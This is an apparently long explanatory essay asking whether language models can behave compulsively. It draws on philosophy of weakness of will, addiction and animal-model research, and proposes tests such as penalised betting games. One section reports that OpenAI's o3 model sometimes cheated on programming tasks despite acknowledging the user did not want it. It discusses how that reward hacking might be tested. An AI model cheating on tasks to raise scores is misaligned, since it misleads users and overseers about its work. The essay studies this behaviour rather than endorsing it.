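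Gary Watson, another philosopher, argued in 1977 that a person who acts from ordinary weakness of will is no freer than one who acts compulsively. Suppose a woman judges that she should have no more to drink tonight and then has another. We would usually call her weak if she could have resisted and compulsive if she couldn't. The encyclopedia entry *Weakness of the Will* sets out Watson's argument against this distinction. She can't have chosen not to resist, because that "would be to change" her judgement, and then she would no longer be acting against it. Watson also rejected the idea that she culpably made too little effort. The only explanation left, he thought, is that she was unable to resist.

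People may change their minds for ten minutes and then change them back. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe the psychologist George Ainslie's account of such shifts, which attributes them to the way people discount the future. On this account, a drinker does what she wants at the time and regrets it by morning. An experiment therefore has to record the model's judgement at the moment of the bet, because a regretful comment afterwards may reflect a different preference.

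Watson kept a distinction between weakness and compulsion. He proposed that weak people lack the self-control that people normally develop, whereas a compulsive desire would overcome even someone who had it. *Weakness and compulsion*, a reply to Watson, defends the common-sense view that compulsive agents are unable to choose what they do. Watson's proposal is easier to apply to a model than Frankfurt's because it requires a standard of normal self-control rather than preferences about motives. Researchers could compare the model with others of similar ability, or test whether ordinary aids, such as a reminder of its goal or an instruction to decide rationally, stop the behaviour. If they do, the behaviour looks more like weakness.

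### Addicts who respond to incentives

The psychologist Gene Heyman and the philosopher Hanna Pickard doubt that addicts are compelled to take drugs. In December 1966, a municipal court in Texas convicted Leroy Powell of public drunkenness. When he appealed, a psychiatrist testified that Powell was "powerless not to drink". *Addiction and the Brain-Disease Fallacy* recounts that Powell then testified that he had taken one drink at eight that morning and stopped because he was due at his trial.

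Like Powell, many addicted people respond to their circumstances. Heyman (2013), in *Addiction and Choice*, drew on a survey of more than 42,000 Americans. Among people who had ever been addicted to cocaine, half had stopped using it at harmful levels within four years. For marijuana it took six years, and for alcohol 16. Each year, a roughly constant proportion of those still addicted stopped, so about a quarter of the cocaine users would remain addicted after eight years and an eighth after 12. The reasons people gave for stopping included money, trouble with the law and the respect of their families.

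Pickard (2017), in *Responsibility without Blame for Addiction*, adds that addicts often choose money over drugs in the laboratory, and that small payments for clean urine samples help people abstain. Some addicts go through withdrawal on purpose to lower their tolerance and make their drug use cheaper.

But if addicts choose, why do they choose so badly for so long? Heyman's explanation relies partly on *melioration*, the tendency to take whichever option is better now, even when doing so makes every later option worse. Suppose that after months of sobriety, an evening of drinking is worth 10 points and a sober evening 8, and that after months of drinking, they are worth 5 and 3. Drinking is always better by two points, so someone who compares only tonight's options will drink every night, even without an irresistible urge, and end up with 5 points an evening instead of the 8 they could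 get by staying sober. A model that compares each bet only with the immediate alternative could lose all its money in the same way.

On the choice view, a researcher should check whether a model changes its behaviour when the incentives change. A considerable advantage of this test is that it doesn't require the model to have desires. But compulsion may leave some room for choice. Henden, Melberg and Røgeberg (2013) argue that drug use can be voluntary and chosen but still compulsive. Averages can also obscure the people who can't stop. In Heyman's figures, about 5% of cocaine users were still addicted well into their forties.

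A change of setting is also ambiguous evidence, because a behaviour that stops in a new setting may still have been compulsive in the old one. *Bridging the Gap between Philosophers of Mind and Brain Researchers* cites research on American soldiers who had become addicted to heroin in Vietnam, only 5% of whom were still addicted in the first year after their return. This shows that their addiction wasn't permanent, but it doesn't show that they could easily have stopped while still in Vietnam.

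### A substitute for the model's own judgement

*The Myth of Zero-Sum Responsibility* describes control as the capacity to recognise reasons and react to them. A thief who would stop if she expected to be caught has some control, while a kleptomaniac who would steal regardless does not. An agent can recognise a reason without reacting to it, which suggests a way to test, without attributing desires to a model, whether it acts against its own judgement.

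The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* explains that a person's "better judgment" is just their view of which option is better overall. To find out a model's judgement, a researcher could show it a game in progress, say that somebody else is playing, and ask what the player should do. In a separate conversation, the model would play on from the same position. If it regularly advises stopping but bets when it is the player, it recognises the reason to stop without acting on it.

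The mismatch could still come from role play, with the model playing a sensible adviser in one conversation and a gambler in the other. The model also loses nothing by giving advice, so a better test would make both choices cost it something. Before a game, for instance, the model could buy a spending limit that it can't later remove. If it buys the limit when it can, and overspends whenever the limit isn't available, its choice about how to play conflicts with its choices during play. An experiment probably can't get closer to Frankfurt's unwilling addict without asking the model how it feels.

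George and colleagues suggest treating hesitation as a sign of conflict in animals, such as slower responses or responses that the animal starts and then abandons. A model's written reasoning can contain something similar, as when it decides to stop and then reasons its way to another bet. However, such passages are common in fiction about gamblers, so they are much weaker evidence than a limit the model has paid for.

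### High value or insensitivity to cost

In *Neural and psychological mechanisms underlying compulsive drug seeking habits and drug memories*, Everitt (2014) argues that drug use begins as a way of getting something the user wants, then increasingly becomes a habit triggered by cues. Control of the behaviour shifts from the lower to the upper part of the striatum, a region deep in the brain. In some individuals, the prefrontal cortex, which normally helps restrain behaviour, also loses control over the habit, and drug use becomes compulsive.

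The main behavioural evidence comes from animals that keep seeking a drug when doing so brings a shock. Hogarth objects that such an animal may be fully sensitive to the shock but value the drug enough to put up with it. He reviewed 15 studies that measured both persistence under shock and the value of the drug. In 11 of them, the animals that persisted also valued the drug more. In the other four, there was no such link, as the compulsion theory would predict. He concluded that high value is the better explanation.

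The count is weaker evidence than it looks. In nine of the 11 studies, the measure of value was a *breakpoint*, the amount of work at which an animal gives up, or something close to it. Work is a cost, as shock is, so an animal that cared little about costs would persist under shock and also have a high breakpoint. In discussing studies of people, Hogarth treats breakpoint as the measure more sensitive to cost, and consumption at a low price as the purer measure of value. By that standard, most of the 11 animal studies can't separate the two explanations.

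His human evidence is stronger. Severity of dependence correlates more consistently with how much people would consume at a low price than with their breakpoint. In a study of 127 student drinkers, those with more severe symptoms chose alcohol over food more often, but they were no less sensitive to delays or to a bigger food reward. However, students with a family history of alcoholism were less put off drinking by imagined responsibilities the next day, which is awkward for his view.

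Hogarth thinks that distress raises the value of drugs. In one experiment, smokers who had just smoked as much as they wanted chose between points for tobacco and points for food. Those whom researchers put in a good mood chose tobacco less often than before, as one would expect of people who had just smoked. Those who felt worse after a procedure to lower their mood chose it more often. They were still pursuing a goal, but their mood had changed how much they valued it.

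Everitt's paper predates Hogarth's review, but it contains the beginnings of a reply. If only some individuals lose control, we may learn little about them from studies of drug users in general. Researchers can also look for a loss of control in the brain. *Impulsivity-Compulsivity Axis* notes that Christian Lüscher and colleagues updated the theory of Everitt and his collaborator Trevor Robbins with findings from optogenetics, which uses light to switch chosen neurons on or off. If changing a circuit made an animal less sensitive to punishment without changing the drug's value to it, Hogarth would find that much harder to explain than a correlation.

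The dispute isn't over. A 2026 review, *Beyond the brain circuit*, describes drug seeking as shifting from goal-directed to habitual to compulsive, after which it no longer responds mainly to consequences. *Does compulsion explain addiction?* (2024) says this theory may fit some animal studies but does not fit human addiction.

The word "value" is also a problem because Hogarth infers value from what people and animals choose. On the neuroscientist Kent Berridge's theory, which the MIT notes also describe, addicts can be driven to take drugs they don't like. An addict might then pay a lot for a drug without having what we would usually call a strong preference for it. Liking is even harder to establish in a model, so a high measured value would show little more than how strongly the model chooses something.

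George and colleagues question why compulsion should determine whether behaviour counts as addiction. People can use drugs heavily and harmfully without being compulsive, and those who don't see their use as compulsive may be less likely to seek treatment. They recommend that researchers who find an animal taking a drug despite shocks report "persistent responding despite adverse consequences", without calling it compulsive. The same caution suits research on models, since a model's betting could be addiction-like even if further tests showed that it wasn't compulsive.

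### Telling the explanations apart

Economists use a *demand curve* to show how much someone consumes at each price. It can help distinguish valuing something highly from being insensitive to its price.

Suppose agents can spin a prize wheel as often as they like during a session, and each spin carries a penalty of $P$ points. The number of spins they take is

$$Q = Q_0 \times 2^{-P/h}$$

where $Q_0$ is the number they take when spins are free, and $h$ is the rise in the penalty that halves their consumption. The ordinary agent has $Q_0 = 20$ and $h = 5$. The keen agent wants twice as many spins ($Q_0 = 40$) but is just as sensitive to the penalty. The unresponsive agent wants the ordinary number when they are free, but it takes twice the rise in the penalty to halve its consumption ($h = 10$). All the numbers are illustrative.

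| Penalty per spin | Ordinary agent | Keen agent | Unresponsive agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 30 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2.5 |

A researcher who tested only a penalty of 10 would see the keen and unresponsive agents each take 10 spins, twice as many as the ordinary agent, and couldn't tell them apart. Free spins or higher penalties would separate them. The breakpoint, taken here as the penalty at which an agent is down to one spin per session, is less helpful. It is about 22 for the ordinary agent, 27 for the keen one and 43 for the unresponsive one. Since both persistent agents have a higher breakpoint than the ordinary one, a raised breakpoint alone doesn't show which kind of agent is being tested. Most of the animal studies that Hogarth counts as support for his view have this problem.

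The curve alone doesn't show why the unresponsive agent responds less to the penalty. This agent takes as many spins at a penalty of 20 as the ordinary agent does at 10. It may give lost points half as much weight, or each spin may be worth twice as many points to it.

To find out, the researcher can offer a different reward, such as puzzles, with the same penalty. If the agent gives up puzzles as quickly as the ordinary agent does, it does care about losing points. But it may just value spins more. Suppose that after five puzzles and five spins, it refuses another puzzle at a penalty of 10 but accepts another spin. The next spin must then be worth more than 10 points to it, and the next puzzle less. Now the researcher offers it either one for free, at the same stage of the session, and it takes the puzzle.

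If the agent does this reliably, no fixed set of values explains its choices, because it gives up more for the spin but prefers the puzzle. This would be good evidence against strong preference, but it wouldn't establish compulsion, because the agent might misunderstand the penalty on spins or be acting from habit. The researcher would still have to explain the penalty clearly and let the agent experience it for a while.

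### Cheating, loops and the Golden Gate Bridge

In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes cheated on programming tasks. When METR asked the model about this, its reply was that the user did not want it to cheat. This resembles compulsion in a person who knows better but can't stop.

The model's answer makes ignorance a less likely explanation, at least if it would have said the same before it cheated. But the working definition also requires the behaviour to have a bad outcome that the model otherwise avoids, and disappointing the user may not be one. If training rewarded high scores, the model may cheat because cheating gets them, which is closer to a strong preference than a compulsion. A better test would make cheating lower the score. A model that stopped as soon as cheating no longer raised its score would be responding to incentives,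 like Powell on the morning of his trial. Compulsion would be a much more serious possibility if the model kept cheating despite the lower score, on tasks it could complete honestly, while avoiding other ways of losing points.

Language models can also get stuck in loops, repeating the same sentence until they run out of room. This is prompt copying, as when a model continues the pattern of its own earlier bets, and each repetition gives it more to copy. Persistence alone doesn't make the loop compulsive, since Martin's forgotten app persists too, and nothing about the loop shows that the model registers a downside to repeating itself. A remark such as "I seem to be stuck" wouldn't show this either, since it may just become part of what the model repeats. A researcher could deduct points for each repetition and see whether the model stops, after checking that it avoids the same penalty in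 other tasks.

In 2024 Anthropic found a sparse autoencoder feature in one of its Claude models that was active when the text was about the Golden Gate Bridge. When Anthropic amplified the feature, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll.

The model's talk of the bridge looked like an obsession, and none of the usual explanations fits very well. For example, nobody had told the model to talk about the bridge, and it had no history of doing so that could have formed a habit. But the demonstration didn't test whether the model would avoid the bridge if mentioning it were penalised. Suppose a researcher told the altered model that each mention would lose it points, and it kept mentioning the bridge while avoiding other topics that carried the same penalty. If it also passed the test for strong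 preference, it would meet the working definition of compulsive behaviour. It would still meet that definition even though Anthropic had caused the behaviour, just as a drug's known effect on the brain doesn't rule out compulsion in a person. Anthropic could, however, end the compulsion by turning the feature back down.

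## How animal models of addiction are validated

A rat that presses a lever for cocaine isn't necessarily addicted to it. In 1961, a year before the first report of rats injecting themselves with morphine, researchers gave thirsty monkeys a lever that sent salt water into a vein. The monkeys learned to press it, which relieved their thirst, and stopped once they could drink freely. *Validation crisis in animal models of drug addiction* (Ahmed, 2010) revived this forgotten experiment to show that self-administration, in which an animal works to receive a substance, is not enough evidence of addiction.

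Addiction researchers have had to decide what an animal must do before they compare it with a human addict. They use the term "animal model" for a procedure that reproduces part of a human disorder in another species, and they judge these procedures by several kinds of validity.

### Kinds of validity

In 1984, the psychologist Paul Willner set out three kinds of validity for assessing animal models of depression, and addiction researchers now use them too.

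*Face validity* means that the animal's behaviour looks like the disorder. For example, a rat that keeps taking cocaine when each dose brings a shock resembles a person who keeps using it after losing a job and a marriage. Belin-Rauscent and Belin, in *Animal Models of Drug Addiction*, think this resemblance helps in designing an experiment but is a poor way to judge one. Rats and people behave so differently that nobody can objectively measure how similar their behaviours are.

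*Construct validity* means that the same mechanism is at work in the animal and the patient. For example, Everitt theorizes that drug seeking gradually becomes a habit. Inactivating the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region involved in habits, affects how rats seek cocaine after long training, but not when they are fairly new to the drug. Brain scans of people also show activity in the dorsal striatum when reminders of alcohol or cocaine make them crave the drug.

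*From concepts to treatment* (Vandaele and Daeppen, 2022) defines construct validity as a resemblance between what brings on the condition in the animal and what brings it on in people. A rat that has dosed itself for months meets this requirement better than one an experimenter has injected a few times. *Understanding Addiction Using Animal Models* (Kuhn, Kalivas and Bobadilla, 2019) raises a concern about cause in behavioural sensitisation, a popular procedure in which repeated injections make an animal run about more and more. A few injections, sometimes just one, are enough, whereas people usually take a drug many times before they have a problem with it.

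*Predictive validity* means that results in the animals carry over to patients. Naltrexone stopped Weiss's rats from pressing for alcohol when they smelled anise, and doctors also prescribe it for alcohol dependence. Risk factors can carry over too, when something that makes the animals worse also makes people worse.

Belin-Rauscent and Belin add *reliability*, which means that repeating the procedure gives the same result. They consider reliability and predictive validity the most important criteria.

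### Three tests for an addicted rat

Deroche-Gamonet, Belin and Piazza (2004), in *Evidence for addiction-like behavior in the rat*, took three of the seven criteria psychiatrists then used to diagnose addiction and turned them into tests for rats that had been taking cocaine for a long time. A patient had to meet three of the seven within a year to be diagnosed. Other laboratories have since adopted the procedure. The details below come from a later version, which Pohořalá, Enkel and colleagues (2021) ran with 45 rats in *Sign- and goal-tracking score does not correlate with addiction-like behavior*.

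Before assessing the rats, the researchers expose them to cocaine in more than 40 sessions. Each rat has a tube into a vein and gets a dose by poking its nose into a hole five times. A second hole does nothing, and pokes there show how active the rat is in general. Each session lasts two and a half hours. A blue light marks three 40-minute periods when cocaine is available, and a different light marks two 15-minute breaks when it isn't.

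The next step measures persistence by counting how often a rat pokes the cocaine hole during the breaks, when the light indicates that no cocaine is available.

The next test measures how hard the rat will work for the drug. In one long session, each dose takes more pokes than the last. The first takes 10, the tenth takes 225 and the twentieth would take 925. The session ends after six hours, or when the rat goes an hour without earning another dose. The number of pokes it made for its last dose is its breakpoint.

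After two ordinary days, the researchers test resistance to punishment. The first poke turns on a green warning light, the fourth delivers a foot shock, and the fifth delivers the cocaine and a second shock. If the rat stops after the third poke, it avoids the shock, and the light goes out after a minute. The score is the number of doses the rat takes, as a percentage of the number it took in an ordinary 40-minute period the day before.

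In the original procedure, a rat met a criterion if it scored in the top third of the group on that test, though Pohořalá and colleagues used the top 40%. Researchers call rats that meet all three criteria "addicted", or more cautiously "addict-like", and treat those that meet none as resistant. According to Belin-Rauscent and Belin, 15 to 20% of the rats exposed to cocaine meet all three.

The relapse test used none of these scores. According to Oxford University Press' *Animal Models of Compulsive Cocaine Use*, the rats went without cocaine for five days. The researchers then gave them a dose and counted how often they poked the hole. Some rats went back to poking often, while others rarely poked. Only those that went back to it had developed the three addiction-like behaviours, which had appeared only after many sessions.

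### How much the cut-off decides

If the three tests were unrelated, only one rat in 27, or about 4%, would score in the top third on all of them, compared with a third of the rats if the tests all measured exactly the same thing. The observed 15 to 20% is between these figures, so the tests seem to measure something in common without being interchangeable. A later study, *Fluorodeoxyglucose-Positron Emission Tomography in Rats with Prolonged Cocaine Self-Administration*, used a cut-off at the top 40% and found that 8 of 43 rats met all three criteria, when about three would be expected by chance.

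But the cut-off also guarantees that only a minority of rats will be classed as addicted. Cantin, Lenoir and colleagues (2010), in *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats*, call the method circular for this reason. Even if cocaine had addicted every rat, no more than a third could pass any one test. Supporters of the procedure often mention that the 15 to 20% of rats it classes as addicted is similar to the proportion of human users who become addicted, but the cut-off makes this similarity weak evidence that the procedure is valid.

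Belin-Rauscent and Belin partly justify the cut-off. In a group of 40 rats, the scores for resistance to punishment fell into two clusters, with 27 rats in the lower and 13 in the higher, so a cut-off near the top third matches a real gap between animals. The scores for persistence and effort showed no such gap, so the cut-off on those tests is still arbitrary. Researchers can avoid using a cut-off by adding up a rat's scores on the three tests, each measured against the group average, and treating addiction as a matter of degree. Pohořalá and colleagues also report this total. *Impaired Synaptic Activity in the Basolateral Amygdala*, published in 2025, uses scores of this kind for rats that drink alcohol.

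In most of these experiments, the addicted rats had not taken more cocaine than the others, so a larger dose doesn't readily explain their behaviour. The 8 rats that met every criterion had taken about as much as those that met none, and *Cocaine addicted rats show reduced neural activity as revealed by manganese-enhanced MRI* found no clear difference in recent intake among 51 rats. In *Pavlovian to Instrumental Transfer Responses Do Not Correlate With Addiction-Like Behavior*, however, the 7 addicted rats, out of 36, were taking more cocaine than the resistant ones by the end of training.

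One way to validate an animal model is to test whether a trait can predict which rats will become addicted. Belin-Rauscent and Belin describe an experiment that measured how much rats liked exploring a new place before they had any cocaine. Of the keenest explorers, 70% went on to meet two or three criteria and all met at least one, while 60% of the least keen met none. Pohořalá and colleagues tested a different trait, whether a rat approaches a signal for food or the place where the food arrives, and found no correlation with the three behaviours. A successful prediction like the first is useful because it doesn't depend only on the later cut-off, and it suggests that some of the difference between the rats existed before they had cocaine.

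### Why exposure matters

An animal that ignores a shock may never have minded shocks, in which case its persistence isn't compulsive under the working definition. In 2004 Louk Vanderschuren and Barry Everitt addressed this by comparing rats at different stages of cocaine use. They taught rats that a signal meant a shock was coming, then presented the signal while the rats were seeking cocaine. According to *Animal Models of Compulsive Eating Behavior* (Di Segni, Patrono and colleagues, 2014), the signal suppressed cocaine seeking in rats with little experience of the drug but no longer did so after a long history of taking it.

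In *Using conditioned suppression to investigate compulsive drug seeking in rats*, Limpens, Schut and colleagues (2014) ran the experiment with both cocaine and sugar to test whether long practice at pressing a lever had the same effect whatever the reward. After extended experience, the warning signal suppressed cocaine seeking less than before but suppressed sugar seeking as much as ever, so practice alone can't explain the difference. Vanderschuren and Everitt found that their rats had not become worse at learning what to fear, which was another possible explanation for the weaker suppression.

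Compulsive behaviour may not require drugs, though, which matters when applying the idea to language models. Di Segni and colleagues describe obese rats that, after 40 days of almost constant access to rich, fatty food, kept eating it even when a signal predicted a shock. In another experiment, rats prone to binge eating tolerated stronger shocks than other rats to reach M&M's, although they were full and could eat ordinary food nearby without a shock.

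With real shocks, researchers also have to rule out the differences in pain that George and colleagues listed, which they can do by measuring the weakest shock that makes each rat flinch, with and without the drug. The result also depends on which action is punished. Belin-Rauscent and Belin describe an experiment with one lever for seeking cocaine and another for taking it. Shocks for pressing the seeking lever suppressed the behaviour more than shocks for pressing the taking lever. After extended exposure, about a quarter of the rats went on seeking cocaine despite the shocks.

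Restlessness could inflate all three scores, since each depends on how often a rat pokes a hole. This could even produce the overlap between the tests that looks like evidence of a single condition. The second hole is there to detect restlessness, but it can't rule out every effect of the drug on activity, because cocaine is a stimulant. Cantin and colleagues found that rats worked twice as hard for cocaine as for water sweetened with saccharin when each reward took more work than the last. They then added a ten-minute pause after each reward, long enough for the burst of energy from the last dose to wear off. With the pause, the rats worked about equally hard for both, which suggests that much of their apparent motivation for cocaine had been an effect of the previous dose.

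The effort test in Pohořalá and colleagues' procedure has a pause of only 40 seconds, so its breakpoints probably include some of this effect. This matters mainly if the effect varies between rats, because those that respond more strongly to the stimulant could pass the test without wanting the drug more than the others do.

### Giving the rats something else to do

All of these experiments kept the rats in cages with very little to do except take cocaine. Ahmed argues that drug use in these conditions may be an ordinary response to having no choice, so he and his colleagues decided to give the rats an alternative to the drug.

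In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007) let rats choose between two levers eight times a day. One gave a dose of cocaine, and the other gave 20 seconds of access to water sweetened with saccharin, which has no calories. Each day, the rats tried each lever separately before choosing, so they knew what both did. The rats weren't hungry or thirsty, and 94% of them preferred the saccharin.

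Lenoir and colleagues tried several ways to reverse this surprising result. They raised the cocaine dose sixfold, and delayed the saccharin by up to 18 seconds in case the rats disliked waiting for the drug to act, but the rats still preferred saccharin. They gave 11 rats cocaine for six hours a day over 18 days, and although the rats' daily intake more than tripled, none of them preferred cocaine when later given the choice. Another group had free access to cocaine for the hour immediately before choosing and took about 15 doses, then switched almost at once to the saccharin lever.

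Cantin and colleagues later pooled five years of these experiments. Only 16 of 184 rats, or 8.7%, preferred cocaine to saccharin, and the figure stayed below 15% even among the rats with the heaviest past use. The average rat became indifferent between the two only when saccharin required about eight times as many presses as cocaine. Three of the cocaine-preferring rats did seem attached to the drug, since they kept choosing it when they were hungry and the alternative was sugar, which would have relieved their hunger. However, three animals are too few to support a strong conclusion.

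Social contact also reduces drug-taking in rats, or even stops it, according to Vandaele and Daeppen. In 2018 Marco Venniro and colleagues let rats choose between a drug (methamphetamine or heroin) and time with another rat, and the rats almost always chose the other rat. Even rats with high addiction scores on a version of the three tests did so. Delaying the social contact, or punishing the rats for choosing it, weakened the preference, but the addiction scores didn't predict by how much.

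That result raises doubts about the three-criteria procedure. A rat that worked hard for a drug and accepted shocks to get it would seem likely to be compulsive, yet it gave up the drug for company.

Results differ between experiments. Pohořalá and colleagues cite one in which rats preferred cocaine to saccharin, and another in which 19% chose cocaine over food. Lenoir and colleagues acknowledge that most monkeys in earlier work had preferred high doses of cocaine to food, even while losing a lot of weight. In some of those studies the monkeys had to work ten times as hard for food as for cocaine, which favoured the drug. In one, however, all the monkeys preferred the highest dose to a sugar pellet when both required the same effort. Monkeys may be more susceptible to cocaine than rats are, or a dry pellet may be less appealing than a sweet drink.

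Ahmed himself sets out a different reply, which accepts the results but questions what they show about addiction. If addiction is a disease that takes away the ability to choose, the rats that switched to saccharin were never addicted, and the choice test identifies the few that are. But if addiction is a bad pattern of choice, as Heyman argues, the rats could have been addicted and the saccharin could have cured them. People who receive vouchers for staying off cocaine often do stay off it, and nobody concludes that they weren't addicted before. Ahmed thinks punishment is ambiguous in the same way, because a rat that stops taking cocaine when shocked may have been resistant all along, or the shocks may have treated it.

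A rat also gets its saccharin within seconds, while the things people give up for drugs, such as a career or their children's trust, take years to build, and their value is hard to feel on a given evening. Turning down the drug may therefore be easier for a rat in the choice test than for a drug user in ordinary life. Even so, the test seems to detect something relevant in people. Ahmed cites a laboratory study in which cocaine users with a diagnosis of addiction chose cocaine over money more often than long-term users without one.

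Under the working definition, the choice experiments are better at ruling compulsion out than at establishing it. If a rat gives up cocaine as soon as it can have a sweet drink, it seems able to stop, at least in that setting. If it keeps choosing cocaine, it might be compulsive or it might value the drug very highly, which is the same uncertainty that Hogarth raised about shocks. A more informative test would combine the two methods by checking whether a rat keeps taking the drug despite a punishment that it avoids in other situations, even when an attractive alternative is available.

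### The record of prediction

Animal models have a good record of predicting which drugs people will abuse. Belin-Rauscent and Belin note that animals will work to obtain every drug that people abuse except LSD. Kuhn and colleagues describe how drug companies therefore use self-administration tests to check whether a new medicine is likely to be addictive.

Animal models of addiction have a poor record of leading to treatments. Vandaele, who works with animals, writes that most of the promising medicines developed in animals have failed to treat addiction in people. The effective medicines she and Daeppen list are naltrexone and nalmefene for alcohol, varenicline and nicotine replacement for tobacco, and methadone and buprenorphine for opioids. None is for cocaine, although by Ahmed's count cocaine features in more than 40% of published research on self-administration in animals. Cantin and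 colleagues had already written in 2010 that the research had identified many possible targets in the brain but no effective treatment for cocaine addiction.

They suggested testing medicines on the small group of rats that still prefer cocaine when given a choice. If most rats in these experiments aren't addicted, a medicine that makes the average rat take less cocaine may only be reducing casual use. The suggestion is plausible, but it will count as an improvement only if the medicines that pass this test also work in people.

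The choice experiments fit one treatment well. Daeppen, a clinician, describes robust results from programmes that pay people to stop smoking or to reduce their drinking and drug use, and rats likewise gave up cocaine for an attractive alternative. The rat experiments deserve little credit for predicting this, though, because clinicians were already testing vouchers for cocaine users in 1991, well before Lenoir and colleagues offered their rats saccharin. Venniro and colleagues have since proposed deliberately starting from a treatment that helps people and building an animal model around it.

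Belin-Rauscent and Belin also count the relapse test as evidence of predictive validity. The test does show that the three scores predict something about the rats beyond what was measured directly. But predicting one behaviour of a rat from another behaviour of the same rat is a more modest achievement than predicting something about patients, and calling both "predictive validity" makes the record look better than it is.

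### Equivalent tests for language models

Each requirement from the animal work suggests an experiment on a language model. The table uses betting as the example.

| Requirement | What it looks like in rats | A test for a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure history | Persistence appears after dozens of sessions with cocaine, and not after equal experience with sugar. | Train a language model on a betting game that rewards winnings, save copies along the way and compare them. Train another for as long on a task without bets. |
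| Persistence without reward | The rat pokes the hole while a light signals that there is no cocaine. | Announce that the game has stopped paying out, allow the language model to leave, and count any further bets. |
| Effort | The rat keeps paying as the price of a dose rises. | Require more and more work for each bet, where the same work could earn points elsewhere. |
| Registered cost | The rat takes cocaine despite shocks that deter it from other things. | Attach a penalty to each bet and the same penalty to a different reward. |
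| Attractive alternative | The rat chooses cocaine over a sweet drink or company. | Offer a bet or a safe task that pays more, after the language model has tried each of them separately. |
| Individual differences | Some rats become addicted and others don't, after the same exposure. | Train several language models in the same way from different random starting points, with a cut-off fixed in advance. |
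| Relapse | The rat returns to the drug after a period without it. | Train the betting away, then give one free bet and see whether the betting resumes in later games. |

Exposure is the hardest of these to apply to a language model. Cocaine taken in one session still affects a rat's brain in the next. A language model with fixed weights has no exposure history beyond its training and the text it is currently processing, so a hundred separate games leave it unchanged. A single very long game gives it a history of sorts, but the model could also be copying the pattern of its earlier bets. Training on the game comes closer to what happens to the rats, because it changes the model itself. The cause should also be plausible, as Vandaele and Daeppen require of animal models. A language model that comes to chase losses because it played for rewards meets that standard better than one trained on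 transcripts of gamblers, because the transcripts would teach it to write like a gambler.

Cantin and colleagues tested rats with a ten-minute pause that kept earlier doses from driving later presses. Starting each round in a new conversation does roughly the same for a language model, by keeping earlier bets from prompting new ones.

A shock hurts a rat without any explanation, but a penalty in a game counts as aversive to a language model only if the model avoids it elsewhere. A language model also doesn't get tired, so the extra effort of a thousand more steps is a loss only if the model could have used them for something it otherwise chooses.

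It is also unclear what should count as an individual. Cantin and colleagues tested 184 rats, but running the same language model through 184 games is like testing one rat 184 times. The games will vary because a model's choices usually involve some randomness, and a top-third rule would label some of them as addicted. Separately trained models are better candidates, but they are expensive, so most researchers will have only a few.

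Relapse is easy to confuse with following a cue. If a researcher tells a language model to stop betting and later mentions a casino, a new bet may only show that the model follows the latest hint. Training the behaviour away first is a stronger test, especially if the free bet comes in a conversation with no other suggestion of gambling and each later game has its own conversation, with separate notes on the score. But a model with fixed weights could carry the effect of the free bet from one game to the next only if it was recorded in those notes, so the researcher may have to deliver the free bet as a little further training.

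Unlike a rat, a language model could pass several of these tests by imitation. Testing the effect of exposure may help most to rule this out. A model that is only imitating a gambler can do so in its first game, without any training on bets, whereas the rats took cocaine for weeks before the warning signal stopped deterring them. If a model's persistence grew with training on the game, but not with equal training on another task, imitation of its original training text would be a less likely explanation, although training on the game might still have taught it to prefer the gambler's role.

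## How brain interventions test for compulsion in animals

Hogarth objected that an animal in the shock tests may mind the shock as much as other animals do and still value the drug enough to put up with it. Watching the animal for longer is unlikely to settle whether this is why it persists. Researchers can learn more by finding a brain difference between animals that persist and animals that stop, changing it, and seeing whether the behaviour changes too.

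The main tool is optogenetics. Researchers inject a virus that gives chosen neurons the gene for a light-sensitive protein, and implant an optical fibre just above those neurons. Depending on the protein, laser light either makes the neurons fire or stops them from firing. The effect starts and stops with the light, so researchers can change the neurons' activity only while the animal is seeking a drug.

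### Cocaine and the prefrontal cortex

Chen, Yau and colleagues (2013), in *Rescuing cocaine-induced prefrontal cortex hypoactivity prevents compulsive cocaine seeking*, trained rats to work for cocaine for about two months. In each trial, a rat pressed a seeking lever until a press brought out a second lever, after an unpredictable wait of around a minute. One press on the second lever delivered the drug. Each session ended after 30 doses or six hours. On the next four days, a foot shock followed the last seeking press in 30% of trials.

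By the fourth day, 32 of the 46 rats had almost stopped taking cocaine, averaging 1.3 doses, while the other 14 still averaged 24. Before the shocks, the two groups had sought and taken similar amounts.

Chen and colleagues then examined neurons in slices of the rats' prelimbic cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex. Neurons from the persistent rats needed almost twice as much current to fire as neurons from the rats that had stopped or from untrained rats. If the rats persisted because these neurons were harder to activate, making the neurons fire should make the rats stop.

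In six persistent rats, a laser activated the region once a second during the seeking stage. The rats were slower to start seeking and earned less cocaine than they had under shock the day before. In four rats that had stopped, silencing the same region had the opposite effect, and they earned more cocaine despite the shocks. Neither intervention made a difference in sessions before the shocks began.

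The comparison used only ten rats, which Chen and colleagues sorted by their scores on the fourth day of shocks. They then compared that day with the fifth, when the laser was on. Animals picked for an extreme score tend to score less extremely the next time, which would push both groups in the directions that Chen and colleagues found. This probably explains little of the result, because the gap between 1.3 and 24 doses is so wide. Shining the laser into rats without the light-sensitive protein would show how much of the change came from this effect.

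### Mice that stimulate their own dopamine neurons

Cocaine affects several chemical systems in the brain, so it is hard to tell which of its effects leads to persistence. All addictive drugs raise dopamine, so Pascoli, Terrier and colleagues (2015), in *Sufficiency of Mesolimbic Dopamine Neuron Stimulation for the Progression to Addiction*, used a laser instead of a drug to make dopamine neurons fire in mice. The mice turned on the laser by pressing a lever. After 15 days of this, they had four days in which every third reward came with a foot shock, and a light warned them before each shock.

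Of 34 mice, 23 kept taking at least 80% of their usual rewards, 10 cut back by more than 80%, and one fell in between. Five of 22 mice persisted when the reward was cocaine, and none of 13 did when it was sugar water. The sugar result was expected, because Pascoli and colleagues had adjusted the shock until it stopped mice from pressing for sugar.

The persistent mice had unusually excitable neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area above the eyes that helps to weigh an action's harms against its benefits. But animals that persist also receive more shocks, and shocks can change the brain. Pascoli and colleagues therefore gave other mice the same shocks as a persistent partner, whatever those mice did. The orbitofrontal neurons of these control mice were no more excitable than those of untrained mice, so the shocks alone hadn't caused the difference.

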